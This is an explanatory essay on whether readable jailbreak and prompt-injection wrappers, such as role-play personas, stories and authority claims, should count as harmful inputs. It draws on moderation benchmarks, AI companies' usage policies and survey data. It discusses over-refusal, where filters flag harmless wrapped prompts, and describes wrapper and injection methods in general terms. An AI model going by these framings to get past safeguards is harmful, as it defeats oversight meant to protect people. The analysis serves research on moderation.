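# Should human-readable adversarial prompts count as harmful inputs?

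## What is a human-readable adversarial prompt, and what is a harmful input?

Large language models are programs that answer written requests, and the companies that offer them train them to refuse some. Many companies also run a moderation tool, which reads the prompt or the answer, labels it, and can trigger a block. A human-readable adversarial prompt is a message in ordinary language, framed so that the model or the tool lets through something it would otherwise stop. The framing might be a role for the model to play, a story, or a claim to some authority. Companies, makers of moderation tools and regulators have to decide whether such a message is harmful because of what it asks for, because of how it asks, or only when both are objectionable. This is difficult partly because the word "harmful" has at least four uses in this field.

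A harmless example shows the difference between a prompt's wrapper and its underlying request. A user who wants to know how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft could ask directly, or could cast the model as a ship's cook in a novel who follows only his own rules, and have a cabin boy ask him about the egg. The role-play is the wrapper. The question about the egg is the underlying request, meaning what the user would receive if the prompt were answered without the framing. In this case that is a boiling time of about six minutes, which is also the answer to the role-play version.

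The ship's cook prompt is a wrapped harmless request, meaning one that would be acceptable if the user asked plainly but is put in a frame typical of evasion. Any sensible model would discuss eggs without the frame, so the prompt is adversarial only in form. If the cabin boy asked instead for something the model's rules forbid, the same frame would make it a true adversarial prompt.

### Readable prompts and machine-made gibberish

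Some adversarial prompts are unreadable. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists optimisation-based attacks separately from manual ones. In an optimisation-based attack, an algorithm searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply. Unless the attacker also constrains the search to favour readable text, the result is often a string of word fragments and stray symbols.

Such strings are easy to detect. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each word fragment given the ones before it. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary sentences. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity in a standard list of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter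 caught every string that the optimiser produced. It also let through every request on the list, as the threshold guaranteed, because it measured only how unusual a text was and not whether it was harmful.

A readable adversarial prompt passes a perplexity filter because it is fluent text with perplexity in the normal range, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy explain in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026). In Google's tests on its Gemini models, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), perplexity filtering worked extremely well against uninterpretable text but poorly against text that a person could read. Detecting readable prompts therefore requires judging their meaning, which is open to dispute.

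### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, hoping to override the instructions of the user or developer. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling any AI reader to recommend a particular egg timer. The user has done nothing improper and is the victim. Prompt injection is possible because, as NIST explains, a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

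People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) wrote a post arguing that they "are not the same thing", but official definitions only partly separate them. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, getting around restrictions on a model's output, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for planted material. But it also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions, so one message can be both a jailbreak and an injection. According to SC Media, OWASP, a body that publishes software security guidance, defines prompt injection as any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. By that definition, a successful jailbreak is always an injection.

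People can disagree about whether a prompt is a jailbreak even when they agree on the definitions. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to the company's statement, which Willison quotes, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report and said that Anthropic was not paying her, called this "the model working as intended". The technique used no story or false identity, and the dispute was over whether the underlying request, to repair code, helps defenders or enables an attack.

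### Four meanings of "harmful input"

In a dataset, "harmful" is a label assigned in advance so that researchers can test moderation tools against known answers. For BELLS, a benchmark of moderation tools, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*) had GPT-4 propose a category for each plainly worded prompt. Two AI safety experts then reviewed the proposals, and a prompt entered the borderline or harmful set only if both agreed. Such labels are still judgements. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation tool, lists cases where the tool's output differs from the label and the label seems less accurate, though the tool's makers are hardly neutral judges of its mistakes. The paper also records the type of jailbreak in a separate set of categories, which shows that a dataset can label a prompt's form separately from its harm.

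In a running service, a "harmful input" is more often a prompt that a moderation tool has flagged. This flag can contradict the dataset label. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt containing a story about a competition at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, which the tool flagged even though the dataset labeled it benign. According to the paper, the tool had learned to react to features such as fictional framing and security vocabulary, which adversarial prompts share with much harmless writing.

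Harmfulness can also be a reason for the model itself to refuse. However, Mariaccia and colleagues found that leading models often answered prompts that they had classified as harmful when asked separately, so a flag does not guarantee a refusal, even from the same model.

In the last, contractual sense, an input is harmful if sending it breaks the service's usage policy, the rules users accept when they use a commercial AI service. The user is at fault, and the consequences fall on their account. If the policy forbids any attempt to get around safeguards, a disguised request might break it regardless of what the user is asking for.

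The ship's cook prompt can count as harmful under one of these meanings and not under another. An annotator who considers only the question about the egg labels the prompt benign, and the model has no reason to withhold the answer, but a tool that has learned to recognise role-play flags it. Whether the user has broken a contract depends on its terms. The reverse can happen with a blunt request for help with a crime. Annotators label it harmful, usage policies prohibit it, and the model has reason to refuse it, but a tool built to recognise jailbreaks may not flag it because it contains no jailbreak.

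### The BELLS grid

The BELLS benchmark, run by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, sorts prompts by harm severity and adversariality. CeSIA's guide, *Metrics Description*, defines harm severity as the potential for harm in the intended output, with three levels: benign, borderline and harmful. Adversariality is the sophistication of the prompt's attempt to get past moderation, and in its simplest form is classed as either direct or adversarial. The researchers collected 990 direct prompts, 330 for each level of severity, and then transformed prompts like these into more than 5,000 adversarial variants. Transforming a prompt this way changes its adversariality but not its severity, which depends on the underlying request.

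| | Direct | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | The plain egg question. A flag counts as a false positive. | The ship's cook. BELLS measures flags but leaves them out of its score. |
| **Borderline** | A question about where to get a free copy of Photoshop. Measured, not scored. | The Photoshop question inside a role-play. Measured, not scored. |
| **Harmful** | A request for help with secretly tracking someone. A flag counts as a detection. | The tracking request inside a role-play. A flag counts as a detection. |

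The borderline row is vague because the lines between benign, borderline and harmful are moral and legal ones, which move with culture, jurisdiction and time. The ship's cook is a stranger case. Nobody disputes that eggs are harmless, yet CeSIA files it under "no consensus on how to behave". Mariaccia and colleagues say this is because "adversarial wrappers add ambiguity even to benign queries".

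The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to detecting direct harmful prompts, a quarter to detecting adversarial harmful prompts, and half to avoiding false positives on direct benign prompts. It omits benign adversarial prompts, so a tool could flag all of them without losing points.

A year later, the same centre took a different approach in the benchmark's successor, *BELLS-O*. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) label a benign request in a jailbreak wrapper as benign and count a flag on it as a false positive, because they "evaluate harmful intent rather than adversarial form". The researchers assembled or generated many of these prompts themselves, with no real user behind them, so "intent" here has to mean what the text asks for. The change affects comparisons between the two benchmarks, because the first's false-positive rate covers only plain questions, while the second's also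 includes wrapped ones. The wrapped harmless request is also the disputed cell of the grid, since one research group has treated it in two ways, in benchmarks that share an author.

The BELLS grid leaves out the intent of the person typing. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, covers "malicious or inadvertently harmful input" and describes two types of query. Explicitly adversarial queries contain language that violates a policy, or are meant to trick the model into saying something unsafe. Implicitly adversarial queries look innocuous but touch on sensitive matters such as health, finance or religion. A parent who asks how much honey to stir into a baby's milk means no harm, but a careless answer could make the child seriously ill, because honey can give infants botulism. On the BELLS grid this is a direct question with no wrapper. Google judges queries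 by how likely they are to make the model break the product's own safety policy. By that measure, the honey question deserves more of a tester's attention than the ship's cook prompt, which looks like a trick but has no answer that could hurt anyone.

### Counting the mistakes

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the rules allow, and under-refusal means answering one that they forbid. For moderation tools, researchers usually report the detection rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that a tool flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that it flags.

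A single word can cause a false positive. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reacts to the verb when a user wants to "kill" a computer process. The frame can also cause one, as with the ship's cook. *SelfGuard* (2026) tests the two causes separately, using 218 harmless image-and-text inputs for each. Its tool flagged 40 of the inputs with alarming wording (about 18%) and 15 of those that gave the model a role or a set style of answer (about 7%). A tool can evidently be better at avoiding one kind of false positive than the other, which a single average would hide.

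The figures also depend on the labels, even when the tool flags the same prompts. Suppose a test set has twenty prompts: ten harmful ones, eight plain cooking questions, and two versions of the ship's cook. A tool flags nine of the harmful prompts, none of the plain questions, and both ship's cooks. If the annotators labelled the ship's cooks harmless, the detection rate is 90% (nine of ten) and the false-positive rate is 20% (two of ten). If they left the ship's cooks out, as the 2025 BELLS score does, the false-positive rate falls to zero. If they labelled them harmful because of the wrapper, the detection rate rises to about 92% (eleven of twelve), and the false-positive rate is also zero. Under any of these labels, if every flag triggers a block, the two users who sent the ship's cook prompts aren't told how long to boil an egg. The harmful prompt that the tool missed becomes an under-refusal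 only if the model answers it.

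## What do AI companies' published rules say about such prompts?

AI companies publish two sets of rules that bear on adversarial prompts: a usage policy and a model behaviour policy, which describes how the model should act, including when it should refuse. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, separates the two because the first governs people and the second governs software. A model may be right to answer a prompt that breaks the usage policy, or to refuse one that complies with it.

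### OpenAI's ban on circumvention

The current edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the heading "Protect people", OpenAI lists prohibited uses of its services. Most are familiar harms, such as threats, terrorism and weapons development, but the list also includes "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", without elaborating on either. OpenAI does not define a safeguard, and it bans circumvention even if the user means no harm and gets nothing harmful from it. An earlier edition, which the software company Databricks hosts on its documentation site, contains both bans in the same wording.

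As OpenAI's rule is worded, evasion is a breach even if it puts nobody at risk. A user could argue that the ban covers only evasion that endangers someone, because OpenAI introduces the list with everyone's right to safety and security. But the same list includes real-money gambling, which OpenAI forbids whether or not a particular bet hurts anyone.

Even so, the ship's cook prompt is probably allowed. OpenAI has no rule against giving a boiling time, so in the ordinary case the user has no safeguard to circumvent.

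But a user who sends the same prompt to find out whether role-play loosens the model's behaviour is running a small safety test that OpenAI did not ask for. OpenAI's policy bans unsolicited testing, with no exception for harmless subjects such as eggs. The policy doesn't define testing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI meant the ban to cover idle curiosity.

A harder case is a user whom a filter wrongly blocks. Suppose a moderation tool blocks a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and the user guesses why and writes "end" instead. That user has knowingly bypassed a safeguard to get something the rules allow. Closing the account would be absurd, and OpenAI says near the top of the policy that it assumes "the very best of our users". But the ban itself makes no exception for this user, or for one who gets past the filter with a story instead of a synonym.

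Putting a harmful request inside a role-play makes little difference to whether the user breaks the rules. For example, a user might ask for help with secretly tracking someone as part of a role-play. OpenAI separately forbids attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by monitoring their private information without authorisation, so the request breaks its rules however the user phrases it. If the role-play works, the user has also circumvented a safeguard.

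If the model refuses, the user has only tried to circumvent the safeguards, and the ban doesn't mention attempts. Another part of the policy does, saying that customers must not "attempt to extract protected reasoning", meaning the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. A lawyer could argue that this difference in wording matters. OpenAI apparently treats attempts as covered anyway, because its *Our commitment to community safety* describes the company's policies as covering "attempts to circumvent our safeguards".

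OpenAI takes the same position on ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. According to OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, users may not bypass "rate limits, restrictions, or safety measures". A rate limit caps how often a customer can use the service, and a user can bypass one without producing any dangerous text. The inclusion of rate limits suggests that OpenAI is protecting the running of its service as well as people outside it.

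### Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who "submits inputs" to the company's products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) was less specific, applying to anyone who used them. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the policy.

Anthropic lists jailbreaking under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", alongside stolen payment methods, unauthorised resale and using a new account to escape a ban. These are mostly offences against the company's service, whereas OpenAI's list mostly covers offences against people. Users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with" the restrictions and guardrails in Anthropic's products without the company's prior authorisation. Anthropic's two examples are getting round the sign-up or log-in process and "instructing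 the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)".

Whether this clause prohibits jailbreaking for a harmless answer depends on its grammar. The words "including by" introduce examples, so a breach need not involve harmful output. The log-in example supports this reading, since a person who bypasses a log-in page has not made the model produce anything. However, a user accused of jailbreaking Claude for an egg recipe could point out that the clause mentions jailbreaking only as a way of obtaining harmful outputs, and that Anthropic says the whole policy is meant to prevent its products from contributing to "real-world harm".

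The clause's intent requirement also helps that user. A person who casts the model as a ship's cook for fun, without knowing that role-play can trigger filters, has not intentionally bypassed anything. A person who adds the cook hoping to slip past a guardrail has the intention, but there is no guardrail against asking about boiling times, and the clause, like OpenAI's ban, doesn't mention attempts. The user who swaps "kill" for "end" has a weaker defense, because they ran into a real guardrail and deliberately got around it. Only the narrow reading of the clause, in which the output has to be harmful, clearly excuses that user.

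The tracking request inside a role-play fits Anthropic's example exactly. It also breaks a separate rule against tracking a person's physical location without consent, so the user breaks Anthropic's rules even if the role-play fails or is left out. The rules are harder to apply when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. For example, Anthropic's clause could not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because people who disagree about whether repaired code is a harmful output will also disagree about whether asking for it is jailbreaking.

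Anthropic notes that real-time safeguards in its products may block some outputs, but adds that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI's policy has no equivalent sentence. The user in the ship's cook example is therefore not in breach of contract just for running into a filter. However, the words "by itself" leave Anthropic free to treat a block as one piece of evidence among others, such as a long run of blocked prompts that differ only in their framing.

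Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a looser rule. The version effective from 8 October 2025 covers people who use Claude.ai and its paid plans, while separate commercial terms cover those who connect through an API key. The consumer terms forbid abusing, harming, interfering with or disrupting the service, and one of the examples is "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". That wording requires neither intent nor harm and makes no exception for authorised work. The consumer terms also incorporate the usage policy, so its more careful clause binds these users as well.

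Anthropic's list of fraudulent and abusive practices also includes behaviour that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a user asked Claude to write the ship's cook prompt for use on ChatGPT, whether this breached Anthropic's policy would depend on whether it breached OpenAI's, which in turn depends on what OpenAI means by a safeguard.

| Rule | Conduct banned | Must the result be harmful? | Must the user intend it? | Exemption |
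|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Circumventing safeguards; unsolicited safety testing | No | No | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Bypassing rate limits, restrictions or safety measures | No | No | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, usage policy, own products | Bypassing restrictions or guardrails | Unclear; harmful output is an example | Yes | Prior authorisation |
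| Anthropic, usage policy, other platforms | Circumventing their guardrails or terms | No | No | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Bypassing systems or protective measures | No | No | None in the clause |

### Stories and credentials

Both companies also have rules about particular kinds of content, and some of these address common wrappers, most clearly fiction. Anthropic forbids sexual content about minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and OpenAI bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". But Anthropic's rule against impersonation does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

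The difference comes from how each kind of content causes harm. A fake statement by a real person misleads only people who think it is genuine, so an honest label removes most of the harm. Sexual material about children is objectionable with or without a label. By the same reasoning, putting the tracking request in a story should not make it acceptable, because instructions that a fictional detective reads aloud would work just as well outside the novel. Neither company states this as a general principle, so users would have to reason this way themselves to work out how fiction affects other prohibited subjects.

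Another common wrapper is a claim about the user, and here the policies depend on facts that the prompt cannot prove. Anthropic allows security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced a more detailed section on attacks against computers and networks, also supported finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. If two people send Claude identical requests, each saying that the owner has agreed, and one of them is lying, only that person breaks the rule. No moderation tool could tell from the text which one is lying. Anthropic partly addresses this outside the conversation by letting some users apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

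Klyman notes that content restrictions generally apply only to requests to generate prohibited material, and that models will classify toxic text if a user asks them to. A teacher who pastes in a manipulative prompt and asks what is wrong with it has not asked for anything the policy forbids, but a filter that reacts to the pasted words would still flag the request.

### Other developers' rules in 2024

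OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies were not typical of the industry when Klyman compared those of 30 developers, using documents gathered up to April 2024. Klyman listed every distinct use that any of the policies prohibited, 127 in all, and checked each policy against the list. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of these uses and OpenAI's 46. At the low end, the search company Perplexity prohibited 12 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, prohibited 6. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral were among those least like the others.

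The list mainly covers harmful content and restricted activities. Disinformation and harassment were the most common entries, each with 26 explicit bans, while only seven developers mentioned weapons. All 30 prohibited generating content that breaks the law, and most prohibited content that impedes the developer's own operations. A company could try to apply that last rule to jailbreaking even if its policy doesn't name it. Klyman argues that jailbreaks are an obstacle to enforcement, because if users can get around the technical measures that support a policy, the developer probably cannot enforce it in many cases.

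Developers also put their rules in different kinds of documents, which affected how much power they had over users. Google had a standalone policy for generative AI. Meta listed 44 prohibited uses in the licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Mistral listed 38 in the terms for its hosted services, but released the weights of Mixtral-8x7B, the files needed to run the model, under a licence with no usage policy. Microsoft and xAI also released the weights of Phi-2 and Grok-1 under licences with no usage policy. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek used their user terms to ban, among other things, content that endangers national security or undermines national unity.

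If someone sends the tracking request inside a role-play to a hosted service, the company can see the prompt and close the account. If they use downloaded weights instead, the developer usually cannot see the prompt, even if the licence forbids the use. Some weights come with no usage policy, so the disguised request doesn't violate one, though it may still be illegal.

Klyman criticises usage policies as blanket bans because they forbid content even when generating it would do more good than harm. One of Klyman's examples is a ban on drug-related content, which can rule out advice on reducing the dangers of drug use along with content about dealing. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's current policy than it would to a list of bans without exceptions, because the policy makes exceptions for authorised security work and disclosed satire. It still applies to OpenAI's ban on circumvention,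 which forbids it even for a good reason unless OpenAI has approved the use.

### Penalties and appeals

OpenAI warns that people who break or circumvent its rules and safeguards may lose access to its systems or "experience other penalties", which it does not list. It also reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes it must do so to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Because this test is about preventing future harm, it does not require proof that the user broke a rule. Users who think OpenAI enforced its policy wrongly can appeal, and the company promises to "work to make things right".

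If Anthropic suspects that a user may have violated its usage policy, it may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Suspicion is a low threshold, and it is in slight tension with the assurance that a block is not in itself a violation. A user whose harmless role-play keeps setting off a filter may come under suspicion without having broken any rule. The consumer terms refer users to Anthropic's support centre for how to appeal "an account suspension or termination". That phrase omits warnings and throttling, which are milder and presumably more likely penalties for harmless role-play.

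Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules set specific penalties for specific offences, so a person who evades a filter to get a recipe faces the same range of consequences as one who evades it to plan a crime. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, and Anthropic reports to the relevant authorities.

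Anthropic's consumer terms let users opt out of having their conversations used to train its models, but the opt-out does not cover material flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to improve its detection of harmful content, among other purposes. A false positive can therefore reduce a user's control over how a conversation is used, even if Anthropic never finds that the user breached the terms. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees if these arise from a breach of the terms or even an "alleged breach".

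When Klyman wrote, little was known about how often companies impose any of these penalties. Of 14 developers with transparency reports, ten disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. A company may hardly ever apply even its strictest clauses, such as a ban with no stated conditions, and anyone it does penalize under them will have had little warning.

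### OpenAI's rules for its models

A usage policy can stay vague until somebody contests a penalty, but a model has to respond to every prompt as it arrives. Companies try to connect the usage policy with the rules for model behavior in training. Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models, which counts a refusal as a mistake if the model wrongly classed a harmless prompt as violating the usage policy. This test works well for the tracking request, but it can be circular for a wrapped harmless request. Whether a refusal to play the ship's cook is a mistake depends on whether the policy forbids the prompt, and Anthropic's present wording leaves that open.

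OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the change because, as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

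*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. By that standard, the underlying request matters more than the role-play around it. Answering the ship's cook prompt would foreseeably help someone boil an egg, whereas answering the tracking request would foreseeably lead to someone being followed, and the role-play does not prevent that.

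The Spec also contains a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes from the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy and the red lines essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself. A user can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction. Guidelines are weaker still, because what the context implies can override them.

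We can therefore analyse a wrapper by asking which rule it is meant to change. When a user casts the model as a gruff ship's cook, the persona affects tone and style, which are largely the user's to choose. The line about following only his own rules is harmless as characterisation, but it cannot release the model from a root-level rule, because users have no authority at that level. A user's claim to speak for OpenAI fails for the same reason. The model does not have to decide whether the claim is true, because only the Spec has root-level authority.

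Claims about the user's own life are harder to handle, because they may be true and may affect what the best answer is. A new part of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people intend. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request. If a user says that a scene is for a novel, months of earlier work on the chapters make the claim more believable, but later requests may still be unrelated to the novel.

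OpenAI's Spec now discusses at length how a model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" may become paternalistic. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

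OpenAI wrote these passages mainly with helpfulness in mind, but they also bear on disguised requests, because handling those requires working out what the user wants. If the request behind the ship's cook framing is a question about eggs, the model can answer it, but if it is a request to track someone, the safety boundaries apply. The danger is that a model reacts only to the framing and assumes bad intent that nothing in the request supports.

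OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Where it is unclear how the Spec applies, its preamble should help to settle the question. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* opened with the aims of empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The third aim could justify refusing some wrapped requests even when the answers would hurt nobody, because they would embarrass OpenAI if shared.

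One rule directly addresses the suggestion that nothing in the conversation is real. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the user describes the task as a simulation or an evaluation. If the ship's cook has access to the user's actual grocery account and provisions the galley by placing an order, the model should assume that the food will be delivered. Mowshowitz finds it strange that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are just as real. The rule also concerns actions, so it helps less with a story that produces only text.

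The new Spec sorts risks into three groups: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. This separates prompt injection, such as the hidden line in the recipe page, from jailbreaking. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disguised requests are often difficult because some signs suggest a game and others suggest a trick.

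Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's principles remain rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and that the October revision widened the gap if anything. The two approaches are likely to fail differently against adversarial prompts. Users can look for cases that a rule's writers did not foresee. A model that relies more on its own judgement may handle such cases better, but a persuasive enough story can mislead that judgement.

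## Should the label depend on what is asked or on how it is asked?

Whether a model follows rules or its own judgement, somebody has to decide which part of a disguised request matters. Annotators and filter makers have four main options. They can label the underlying request and ignore the wrapper (the request rule). They can treat evasion as a violation in itself, whatever the user asked for (the evasion rule). They can label harm and evasion separately, with different consequences (the two-label rule). Or they can leave the prompt unlabelled and judge only the answer (the answer rule).

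Six cases help to compare them. Two are familiar: the ship's cook who is asked about an egg, and the request for help with secretly tracking someone inside a role-play. The other four are:

- **The bare template.** A user pastes in a long script telling the model to play a character who has no rules, and asks nothing.
- **The novelist.** A writer wants a stabbing described from the victim's point of view, says it is for a book, and is telling the truth.
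- **The curious copier.** A bored user copies a template from a forum, along with the question that came with it, which asks for an illegal drug recipe. The user has no plans to make the drug.
- **The person in distress.** Someone who is thinking about suicide asks what dose of a medicine would be fatal, and says the question is for a story. There is no story.

### Labelling the request

In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by what it asks for. For their own jailbreak dataset, they started with 720 plain prompts, 620 harmful and 100 benign, and put each through the same range of disguises. Each of the 6,406 resulting variants kept the label of its original prompt. The researchers didn't have to guess what a disguised prompt was asking, because they had made it from a request they already knew.

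The best argument for labeling a prompt by what it asks is that the wording around a request, such as a story, does not change what people can do with the answer. Under this rule, adding a story neither helps nor hurts the user.

Some developers try to teach models to identify disguised requests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes a training method in which a teacher model writes out the main intention behind each instruction. For an adversarial instruction, the written reasoning connects the disguise to the harmful request it hides. For a harmless one, it is just a careful rereading. Using both kinds matters because a model trained only on disguised harmful requests might learn to see harmful intent in harmless instructions too.

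Outside a laboratory, however, the tool doesn't receive the plain version of a prompt, and sometimes there isn't one. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reproduces a template from earlier research that has a placeholder where the question should go. The request rule gives no label to such a template. BELLS-O also includes 1,364 jailbreak prompts that other researchers collected from real users, and Waibl and colleagues score all of them as harmful. If any of these lack a question, their label comes from their form, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

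The novelist's prompt raises a different difficulty because the novelist wants the story itself. Removing the story would leave a question about stabbing that the novelist never asked.

A defender of the request rule can answer this by looking at what the user would receive. The novelist would receive a scene, and a frightening scene doesn't help anyone stab a person. If the novelist wanted a poisoning accurate enough to copy, the answer would also contain a method, and the request should be labeled harmful for that reason. The bare template can count as harmless by default, since it asks for nothing, and the next message can get its own label. But the model will read that message together with the template, so a tool that applies the rule has to read the whole conversation too.

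### Treating evasion as a violation

The evasion rule is common in practice, but its supporters have left out much of the argument for it. OpenAI bans circumvention without giving reasons. Many moderation tools apply something like the rule by accident. Waibl and colleagues found that specialised jailbreak detectors "key on adversarial form rather than harmful intent", which they report as a fault.

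An anonymous reader comes closer to arguing for a label based on how a prompt asks. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models, one of whom had published a collection of jailbreaks. The reader complained to this person that publicising them had made jailbreaking "a new passion", and wished the article had never appeared. The reader objected to the spread of the technique, regardless of what any one prompt asked for.

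A fuller case for labeling by how a question is asked would start with intent. Nobody needs a lawless sea cook to find out about eggs, so the user must have included the cook for some other reason, possibly to test the wrapper on a harmless question before asking a harmful one. If the company acts only on the harmful question, the test has no consequences. Other people can also reuse the wrapper. The interviewees described borrowing and adapting each other's prompts in group chats and on Twitter, and one compared this to improvised comedy.

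People use jailbreaks for many reasons besides getting past a refusal. Fortune (2023) describes a jailbreak writer named Albert who used them for a harmless request, imitations of Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT would write these without a jailbreak, but Albert thought the jailbroken version was closer to Hemingway's concise style.

The argument from reuse is also weaker than it looks. Inie and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts are fragile, because developers keep updating their models and a prompt that works today may soon fail. Public sharing also helps defenders, since model developers consulted the collections that prominent jailbreakers put online. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers who study attempts to make models fail commonly said they took up the subject because they had seen users get round safeguards and post the conversations.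 If companies punished every harmless attempt, people would probably keep making them but stop sharing them publicly.

A company could reply that banning such prompts doesn't accuse anyone of malice. A bank can forbid customers to try the vault handle without calling them thieves, because its staff can't tell which customers are just curious. This is a reasonable defence of a ban, but it gives less support to the label "harmful", because the bank would object just as much if the vault were empty. On this defence, the ship's cook prompt at most breaks the company's rules, and grouping it in a dataset with requests for help with crimes confuses breaking those rules with seeking harmful help.

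### How much a wrapper reveals about intent

A wrapper is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that people with bad intent are likelier than others to use one. In the language of probability:

odds of bad intent after seeing the wrapper = odds before × (share of ill-intentioned users who write wrappers ÷ share of other users who do)

People tend to underestimate the second share. Grosse and Ebert surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the person had ever tried to make it produce something it had deliberately refused. Of those whose answers they counted, 28% (231 people, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample) had tried, about half of them more than once.

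Their reasons were spread almost evenly, with 129 exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanting entertainment and 120 wanting specific information. More than a hundred people gave two or three of these reasons. Two others wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene in it, which is similar to the novelist's case. The other knew that the chatbot had misread a message and added, "I was doing nothing wrong".

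Suppose one user in a thousand means harm, and all of them use wrappers. If 28% of other users have tried a wrapper too, about one wrapper user in 280 means harm. But 28% is too high for wrappers, because Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include simply asking again. If the true share is 5%, about one wrapper user in 50 means harm. A wrapper user is then about 20 times as likely as the average user to mean harm, but the great majority of wrapper users are still harmless. The one in a thousand and the 5% are invented, and nobody should base a policy on them, but the result would reverse only if wrappers were much rarer or harmful users much more common.

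The survey also has a weakness. It doesn't show whether the 120 people who wanted specific information were looking for something harmless, such as a soup recipe, or something harmful, such as instructions for making a bomb. Someone who wanted the bomb instructions might also have ticked "entertainment".

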